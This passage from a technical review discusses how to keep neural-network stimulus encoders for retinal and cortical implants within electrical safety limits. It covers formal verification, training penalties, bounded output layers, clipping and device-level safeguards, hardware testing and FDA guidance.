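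| Power-grid networks | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | electricity demand near a known workable case | 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 69 problems |
| Lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | full range of both inputs | 20 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 32 problems |
| Control-system networks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | full range of system states | 6 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 12 problems |
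| Retinal encoder | 45 million | 2,401 pixels and 13 patient parameters | every image and patient | not attempted |

The photograph classifier is three times the size of the retinal encoder, but each proof covers only changes to a single photograph. The proofs that cover a network's full input range are for networks with at most six inputs. A proof for the retinal encoder therefore seems plausible for small changes around one image and one patient, but none of these results suggests that a verifier could cover every possible image and patient.

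Verification can be difficult even when the input is allowed to change only slightly. Researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them easier to verify. For some of these networks, the properties allowed each pixel to change by only one or two brightness levels out of 255. α,β-CROWN reached the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of the properties, including 14% of those for one network.

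The power-grid problems are the most similar to checking an encoder's safety limits. Their networks predict how a grid should operate, and the properties require voltages, generator output and power flows to stay within bounds or close to them. Some of the formulas were too complicated for the competition's older specification format, so the developers added layers to the network that do the calculations. A retinal encoder's developer could likewise add layers that multiply phase length by amplitude for the charge limit and by frequency for the timing condition.

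The limit on active electrodes may be harder to prove, because each electrode switches abruptly from inactive to active in the count. In the competition, networks for recognising traffic signs used similar switches. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties of these networks, but no verifier proved any of the others. A developer could avoid the switch by counting every electrode whose upper bound on current is above zero. If that count is at most 100, the limit holds, but loose bounds could cause many inactive electrodes to be counted.

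Nobody can prove that the retinal encoder Downing and colleagues tested is safe for all images, because they have already found violations. A developer would first have to change the encoder or restrict the images it receives. The cortical encoder's output ceiling already limits the charge to 21.76 nC for every image, so proving that bound doesn't require a verifier.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, while the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, made none. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

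Rounding also introduces error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round each result. An output very close to a limit could pass on one processor and fail on another. A developer could allow for this by proving that outputs stay within a slightly stricter limit, such as 20 nC instead of 20.4 nC.

### A valid proof of the wrong property

A proof covers only the property that someone stated. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, studied networks that read electrical brain activity (EEG) and identify which of four movements a person is imagining. The study checked a guarantee of the form

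$$\lVert m(x+\delta)-m(x)\rVert\le L\varepsilon$$

where $m(x)$ is the network's list of scores for the four movements, $\delta$ is a change to the EEG signal of size at most $\varepsilon$, and $L$ is an upper bound on how strongly the network can amplify a change. The guarantee held for all nine subjects at every size of change tested. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, however, a gradient-based attack reduced average accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, from 59.4% to 33.7%. Guessing would give 25%.

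Both results can hold because the guarantee limits how far the scores can move, while accuracy depends on which score is highest. Suppose the correct movement scores 2.0, another scores 1.5, and the guarantee allows a total change of 10. Lowering the first score by 0.3 and raising the second by 0.3 reverses their order and stays well within that limit. If $L$ is a correct upper bound, the inequality must hold for every subject, so passing the check nine times doesn't show whether the decoder is reliable.

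Bindra also calculated a stronger guarantee, under which the decision can't change if the gap between the two highest scores exceeds about $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. It covered none of the examples at any nonzero size of change, so it gave no false assurance. Two conventional decoders lost 33 and 24 percentage points under the same attack, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to neural networks. The network also lost 31 points under random noise at the strongest setting, so a large loss doesn't require an attacker.

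A developer of stimulus encoders could make the same mistake by proving that small changes to an image alter the current by at most 5 µA. If an image produces 118 µA, a slightly altered copy could still produce 123 µA, which exceeds the cortical limit. Proving that the output stays within the charge limit would rule this out, but it would not cover total current or the number of active electrodes. These limits are explicit formulas, so the developer can at least state the right properties to prove.

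### When the safety check lacks information

Some harm depends on conditions that the stimulus doesn't reveal. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) examines a similar problem in robots. Its encoders, which are unrelated to visual prostheses, each compress the robot's physical state into a few numbers, and a safety filter uses only those numbers to decide whether an action is safe.

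One example is a cart that moves along a track to balance a pole. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but discards the cart's position. In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same angle, but the cart started at different positions and speeds. The compressed numbers and control commands matched between the runs at every moment, yet the cart ran off one end of the track after 1.8 seconds in one run and off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds in the other. No monitor that receives only those numbers and commands could distinguish the runs, even with a perfect model of how the numbers change.

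Whether a guarantee is possible depends on how differences in the discarded part of the state change over time. If they shrink, a safety margin can account for them. If they grow without limit and affect safety, as with the cart's position, no margin is large enough. Mootz and colleagues prove a precise version of this for linear systems, under conditions such as a bounded set of starting states. They also give a lower bound on true safety with two margins, one for errors in the model and one for how much safety can vary between states the encoder can't distinguish.

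They then trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart. One encoder in each pair also had to preserve enough information to recover the cart's position. With the main settings, the estimated guarantee was strong enough to be useful for 29 of the 30 encoders with this requirement, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that completed the test. Model error did not identify the better group, since it was slightly higher on average for the encoders with the requirement. The estimates came from sampled runs, so they do not certify any of the encoders. A weak guarantee also does not necessarily mean that an encoder is dangerous, since all but one of the ordinary encoders kept the cart on the track.

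In an implant, heat from earlier pulses is a hidden condition that fades, so a safety margin might cover it if the total heating has a known limit. Corrosion and scar tissue are also hidden, but they can build up over years. A proof based only on the encoder's output gives the same result for a damaged electrode as for an intact one that receives the same stimulus, so the safety check would also need measurements of the electrode, such as its impedance.

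## Keeping outputs within limits by training, by design or by the device

If the safety limits are simple formulas, a developer could enforce them on every stimulus and never test the encoder for violations. Checking a retinal stimulus takes only 452 comparisons, and a program can always repair a stimulus that fails. None of the four conditions sets a minimum, so lowering an amplitude, a frequency or a phase length can't break a condition that the stimulus already meets. The program can therefore keep lowering settings until every condition holds, though in the worst case this means switching off all the electrodes.

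Every implant should have such a check. But a repair changes what the user sees, and an implant that often dims the image or removes parts of it works poorly even if every pulse is within the limits. A check also can't protect the user from a limit that is too high. Developers therefore have reason to keep the encoder's outputs within the limits, so that the device rarely has to correct them.

### Penalties during training

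One way to do this is to add the limits to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}=d(t,\hat t)+\lambda\sum_k \max(0,\;r_k-1)^2$$

Here $d$ is the image error, $r_k$ is the violation proportion for limit $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A stimulus within every limit adds no penalty, while one that exceeds a single limit by 50% adds $0.25\lambda$. Training with this penalty favours stimuli that are safe and still produce a good image, which repairing the outputs later cannot do.

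Downing and colleagues tested cruder L2 penalties, which raised the loss for long pulses or high frequencies even when the stimulus was safe. Their duration penalty reduced charge violations but increased total current violations. The formula above would still penalize an encoder that stayed within one limit by exceeding another.

The best evidence that safety need not reduce image quality comes from *End-to-end learning of safe stimulation parameters for cortical neuroprosthetic vision* (Küçükoğlu, Rueckauer and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a cortical encoder on navigation videos to choose amplitude, pulse width and frequency within safe levels. Their simulator predicted the size and brightness of the phosphenes and how these change over time. Keeping to safe levels did not reduce the quality of the images reconstructed from the phosphenes, and it consistently made the phosphene images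 more meaningful.

This improvement may occur because limits on stimulation discourage patterns that a decoder can learn to read but a person could not. An example is the inverted letters for which an earlier encoder switched on nearly every electrode. However, the result comes from simulation, so it doesn't show that a patient would prefer the safer stimuli.

Accounts of this encoder differ on how strictly it enforces the limits. Küçükoğlu and colleagues write that its stimulation parameters satisfy the safety constraints, and *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* says they stay within "biologically safe bounds". Downing and colleagues say the method penalises unsafe stimuli during training, and group it with work that equates safety with delivering less current or charge. The difference matters because a hard bound applies to every image, while a penalty only makes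 violations less likely.

A small example shows why. Suppose the image error for one electrode is lowest when its charge is 20% above the limit, and grows with the square of the distance from that point. Training then minimises

$$(r-1.2)^2+\lambda(r-1)^2$$

which is lowest at $r=(1.2+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$ the charge settles 10% above the limit, with $\lambda=9$ it settles 2% above, and with $\lambda=99$ it settles 0.2% above. A heavier penalty brings the charge closer to the limit but never within it. The developer can fix this example by starting the penalty at 90% of the limit, which for $\lambda=9$ moves the lowest point to 0.93.

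A safety margin of this kind still doesn't guarantee that outputs for other images will stay within the limit. Training lowers the average loss over the training set, and the finished encoder no longer calculates the penalty. If an unfamiliar image leads to three times the permitted charge, the network has no mechanism for reducing it.

Penalties are more dependable when there is a single output to check. *Percept-Aware Surgical Planning for Visual Cortical Prostheses with Vascular Avoidance* (Pogoncheff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one to plan where to place electrodes in the visual cortex. The program chose positions that improved the predicted percept and penalised any electrode within 300 micrometres of a blood vessel. Adding the penalty reduced the number of electrodes that were too close from many to none, and lowered the similarity between percept and target by only 1.7% for handwritten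 digits and 4.4% for photographs.

A surgical team can measure every distance in such a plan before operating. If one electrode is too close, they can run the program again, which takes less than ten minutes. But a stimulus encoder produces a new output for every camera image, so a clean result on one set of images doesn't guarantee that its outputs for other images will stay within limits.

Readers should also check what a developer means by "safe". *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* says that its encoder produces safe stimulation parameters, but none of the four terms in its training loss depends on a safety limit. Three compare the percept with the target, and the fourth makes the percept smoother.

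### Bounds built into the encoder

A bounded output layer can rule out some violations for every possible image. A common choice is the sigmoid function, which gives an amplitude of

$$a=\frac{a_{\max}}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the value from the earlier layers. Unlike the ReLU in the original retinal encoder, the sigmoid can never output more than $a_{\max}$. The developer still has to put the bound in the right place. The cortical encoders have a ceiling, but it is 6.7% above their charge limit.

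Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with an electrode deep in the brain. In *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to adjust the stimulation in a simulated rat brain, combining bounds with a penalty. They limited the frequency to 180 hertz, the pulse width to between 60 and 400 microseconds, and the current to 250 µA.

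These separate limits also restrict combinations of settings. If the pulse width is the length of one phase, the longest pulse has two 0.4-millisecond phases and takes 0.8 milliseconds. At 180 hertz a new pulse starts every 5.6 milliseconds, so each pulse ends before the next begins. The charge per phase can't exceed 250 µA times 0.4 milliseconds, or 100 nC. No brain signal can make the controller exceed that charge, but whether it is safe depends on the size of the electrode.

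Unlike the hard limits, which guarantee that the current stays within bounds, the penalty in the training reward only encourages the controller to use less energy. It applies only when the abnormal brain activity is already below a threshold. Above the threshold, the reward depends on the brain activity alone, so only the hard limits restrain the current. In the simulation, the controller reduced the abnormal activity by 45.2% and delivered 80% less charge than continuous stimulation.

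This approach works less well for a large array. With only separate caps on each electrode, a developer would have to set each cap at 60 µA to guarantee a total of at most 6 mA from any 100 electrodes. That is well below what the three Argus II users described earlier needed to see a phosphene. The encoder would be safe but nearly useless, so the limit on total current has to apply to the whole array.

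A developer could instead build the formulas for the limits into the output layer. For each electrode, the network would output a frequency $f_i$ and two fractions between 0 and 1, $u_i$ and $v_i$. The phase length and amplitude would then be

$$p_i=\frac{500\,u_i}{f_i},\qquad a_i=\frac{628\,v_i}{p_i}$$

in milliseconds and microamperes. The first formula ensures that $p_i f_i$ never exceeds 500, so every pulse fits. The second ensures that the charge never exceeds 628 nC. At 50 hertz with both fractions at 0.5, for example, the phase lasts 5 milliseconds and the amplitude is 62.8 µA, which gives 314 nC. Further steps would have to set a minimum phase length, switch off all but the 100 strongest electrodes, and scale down the currents if their total exceeds 6 mA.

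With this layer in place during training, the forward model predicts the percept from the stimulus that the device will actually deliver, so the encoder can learn to make the best use of a limited current. However, training can stall near a bound. When $z$ is very large, changing it hardly alters the sigmoid's output, so the gradient is close to zero and training does little to lower an amplitude that is too high for the image.

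Designing an encoder to use little stimulation also makes the limits easier to meet. *Stress-Based Assessment of Bio-Inspired Phosphene Vision Encoding* (Lee, 2026) compared four encoders on letters and photographs under increasingly severe disturbances. The sparse encoder had almost no safety burden and was still competitive in accuracy. Safety burden and accuracy were only loosely related across the encoders, so testing one could not replace testing the other. However, the measure of burden is a proxy with no direct link to tissue damage, and the comparison comes from a single run.

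### Clipping at every step

Another approach replaces the trained network with a calculation for each image. In *Training-Free Stimulus Encoding for Retinal Implants via Sparse Projected Gradient Descent*, Konermann, Wu and colleagues use a linear forward model, which predicts the percept as $Ps$. The list $s$ contains one amplitude per electrode, scaled so that 0 is off and 1 is the maximum. Each column of the matrix $P$ is the image that one electrode produces alone. The program repeatedly updates the amplitudes to bring the percept closer to the target image $x$:

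$$s\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(s-\alpha g\big),\qquad g=P^{\mathsf T}(Ps-x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert Pg\rVert^2}$$

The gradient $g$ shows how the error changes with each amplitude, and $\alpha$ is the step that would lower the error most if there were no bounds. The clip then sets negative amplitudes to 0 and amplitudes above the maximum to 1.

Clipping at every step gives a different result from solving the problem first and clipping afterwards. Suppose each of two electrodes lights its own pixel at full brightness and the other's at 90%, and the target brightnesses are 1 and 0.5. The exact solution is an amplitude of 2.89 for the first electrode and −2.11 for the second, because the negative current cancels the excess light. Clipping these amplitudes gives 1 and 0, which makes the second pixel almost as bright as the first (0.9 against a target of 0.5).

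If the program starts with both electrodes off, its second step also gives 1 and 0 after clipping, but the program then continues. The next three steps lower the first electrode to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.82, and it eventually settles at 0.80. The second pixel is then at 0.72, and the total squared error has fallen from 0.16 to 0.09. Unlike the exact solution, which relied on a current that the device could not deliver, the repeated steps find the best stimulus within the device's limits.

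Konermann and colleagues tested both methods on images of clothing with a simulated 784-electrode implant. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. The typical error is a tenth of the maximum brightness at 20 decibels and equals the maximum at 0. The first method shrinks the image to the electrode grid with a standard Lanczos filter. The "before repair" column uses the linear model and allows impossible currents, while the other columns use a more realistic, nonlinear model.

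| Simulated patient's phosphenes | Shrunken image | Exact solution, before repair | Exact solution, after repair | Clipping at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, slightly elongated | 19 | 125 | −14 | 24 |
| Small, very elongated | 10 | 102 | −19 | 13 |
| Large, slightly elongated | 12 | −25 | −47 | 15 |
| Large, very elongated | 12 | 1 | −35 | 13 |

For the patients with small phosphenes, the exact solution was nearly perfect until the researchers removed the negative currents and rescaled the rest, which made it far worse than shrinking the image. Some of this drop comes from the change of forward model, but probably only a little. For the second patient, clipping at every step needed no such correction and fell from 18 to 13 decibels between the two models, whereas the exact solution fell from 102 to −19.

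The comparison shows the risk of training an encoder without limits and letting the device correct its outputs. But it is an extreme case, because the exact solution depends on negative amplitudes, which a network with a ReLU output layer can't produce. A trained encoder might need much smaller corrections.

Calculating each stimulus also takes time, and the results in the table come from 10,000 steps per image. With 225 electrodes, a step took 0.44 milliseconds on the researchers' graphics processor, so 10,000 steps would take more than four seconds. At that speed, an implant that updates 20 times a second has time for about 113 steps per update. The method needed only 16 steps to match the shrunken image, and starting from the previous frame's solution could reduce that number. Every intermediate result is also within the bounds, so the device can stop at any point and use the current result.

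The bounds apply only to individual amplitudes. If a bright scene drove all 225 electrodes to a maximum of 120 µA, the total current would be 27 mA, more than four times the limit in the encoder tests.

A developer could enforce the limit on total current by subtracting the same amount from every electrode, stopping at zero, until the total is low enough. With a limit of 400 µA, currents of 300, 200 and 50 µA would become 250, 150 and 0. The limit on active electrodes is harder to enforce. The program could keep only the 100 strongest currents after each step, but an early choice of electrodes might prevent it from finding a better set later.

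### Safeguards in the device

The device itself can enforce limits after the encoder has produced a stimulus. Downing and colleagues write that clinical systems typically rely on firmware or hardware to clip, rescale or drop unsafe stimuli. This protects the patient from errors anywhere in the encoder, including ones nobody thought to test for. It also works with any encoder, because the device checks only the stimulus. But the designer has to decide what the device should do with a stimulus that exceeds a limit.

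Suppose the encoder represents a letter E with 24 electrodes at 300 µA each. The total is 7.2 mA, which exceeds the 6 mA limit. If the device multiplies every current by 0.83, each electrode delivers about 250 µA. In the 2023 forward model by Granley and colleagues, the phosphenes become dimmer and about 17% smaller, but the letter keeps its shape. But a patient who needs 274 µA to see a phosphene may lose most of the letter.

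Switching off four electrodes also brings the total to 6 mA and leaves the other 20 at full strength. If those four form most of the bottom stroke, the user sees something closer to an F. An encoder trained with the limit could have produced a thinner E with 20 well-chosen electrodes, but the device receives only the currents, with no information about which ones matter to the letter.

The device could also deliver the stimulus in two groups of 12 electrodes, a few milliseconds apart, so that the current never exceeds 3.6 mA. *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025) suggests presenting objects in parts so that filled shapes can be shown within the strict limits of today's implant trials. Using two groups keeps every electrode at full strength, but it doesn't reduce the charge per electrode and leaves less time for long pulses.

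The same study shows that a simulated image can depend heavily on currents a patient would never receive. Because of a programming error, the simulated phosphenes needed 600 µA to reach the brightness participants saw. That is about nine times the average current at which implant users detected phosphenes. At clinical currents, a few frames of continuous stimulation would produce similar brightness, but the phosphenes would be about half as wide. A device that clipped the current would therefore show users a different image from the one in the study.

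The device can also correct an impossible pulse in more than one way. For example, a pulse with two 12-millisecond phases doesn't fit at 200 hertz, because a new pulse starts every 5 milliseconds. The device can shorten both phases to 2.5 milliseconds or lower the frequency to about 42 hertz. In the 2023 forward model, shortening the phases doesn't change the phosphene's brightness, but for the typical patient described earlier, it changes the shape from almost round to about 20% longer than it is wide. Lowering the frequency keeps the shape but cuts the frequency-dependent part of the brightness by nearly four fifths.

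Shortening the pulse looks like the better repair here because it also cuts the charge by 79%, but it would defeat the purpose of an encoder that uses long pulses deliberately. The 25-millisecond phases that Lu and colleagues tested fit only at 20 hertz or below. At 50 hertz, a device would have to cut each phase to 10 milliseconds.

Downing and colleagues emphasise that repairing outputs in the device hides how often the encoder exceeds a limit. An encoder that exceeds one on one image in ten looks as safe at the electrodes as an encoder that does so on one in a million, so the developer can't tell that the first needs retraining.

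Clipping also delivers every over-limit request at the limit itself. If the limit is 628 nC and the encoder requests 700, 900 and 5,000 nC, the device delivers 628 nC for all three. If the true limit for that patient is 500 nC, all three stimuli are harmful, but the log of delivered stimuli contains no violations. An encoder that normally stays well below the device's limit would leave more room for an error in setting it.

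### What still needs testing

A training penalty requires the most testing, because the developer has to count violations on ordinary images, search for others by fuzzing, and repeat both after each retraining. If the output layer enforces every limit, the developer can check the formulas, units and rounding instead. A scene that pushes many outputs to their bounds may still produce a safe but unrecognisable image, so the developer should look for such scenes and test them separately.

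When the device enforces the limits, the most useful figure is how often it changes a stimulus. It should record the encoder's original stimulus, the one delivered and the limit that forced the change. At 20 stimuli per second, changing 2% of them would mean 1,440 altered stimuli an hour. The developer can then run the forward model on the delivered stimuli and recalculate the loss for the altered ones alone, since an average over all images could hide an increase.

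These calculations assume that the hardware delivers what the software specifies. A hardware-in-the-loop trial tests this by connecting the encoder to a real stimulator, feeding images to the encoder and measuring the current at the electrodes. The tester can use images that caused violations in a fuzzing search, to check that the device blocks each violation. This would reveal, for instance, a charge limit entered in the wrong units.

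It could also reveal problems that the four formulas don't cover. Suppose an electrode and its surroundings have a resistance of 40 kilohms. A current of 200 µA then needs 8 volts, so a stimulator that can supply only 6 volts delivers 150 µA. If the shortfall affects only one of the two 0.45-millisecond phases, each pulse leaves 22.5 nC of unbalanced charge. At 20 hertz, that adds up to 450 nC every second, even though the requested stimulus passed every check.

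Electrodes in salt water can provide evidence about impedance, charge transfer and heat, but studying the long-term response of tissue requires animals or patients. Downing and colleagues propose hardware trials as the next step. They also suggest using violations found in tests as a training signal to improve the next version of the encoder.

### What the FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

The current version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) addresses changes that manufacturers make to AI models. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes how the manufacturer will modify an AI-enabled device and assess each modification. The firm also notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

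Retraining is an obvious change to include in a plan for a stimulus encoder, because two networks with the same design and almost the same loss can differ greatly in their violations. The plan could fix pass marks in advance and require the manufacturer to repeat the fuzzing search and measure the repair rate for each new version.

Another guidance document covers AI-enabled device software from design to use. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the guidance encourages developers to describe the model openly, validate its performance and safety in representative groups of patients, address bias early, and monitor the device after it goes on sale. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority group of its planned device guidance.

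These expectations are general, so an encoder's developer has to turn them into specific tests. Representative patients would have to differ in phosphene shape and in the current they need, because both affect how close a stimulus comes to the limits. The device's record of repairs would be a good start for monitoring. If the repair rate rises from 0.1% to 2% after a patient moves house or replaces the camera, the encoder is probably receiving images unlike those in its tests, and the manufacturer can investigate before the patient has to report a problem.
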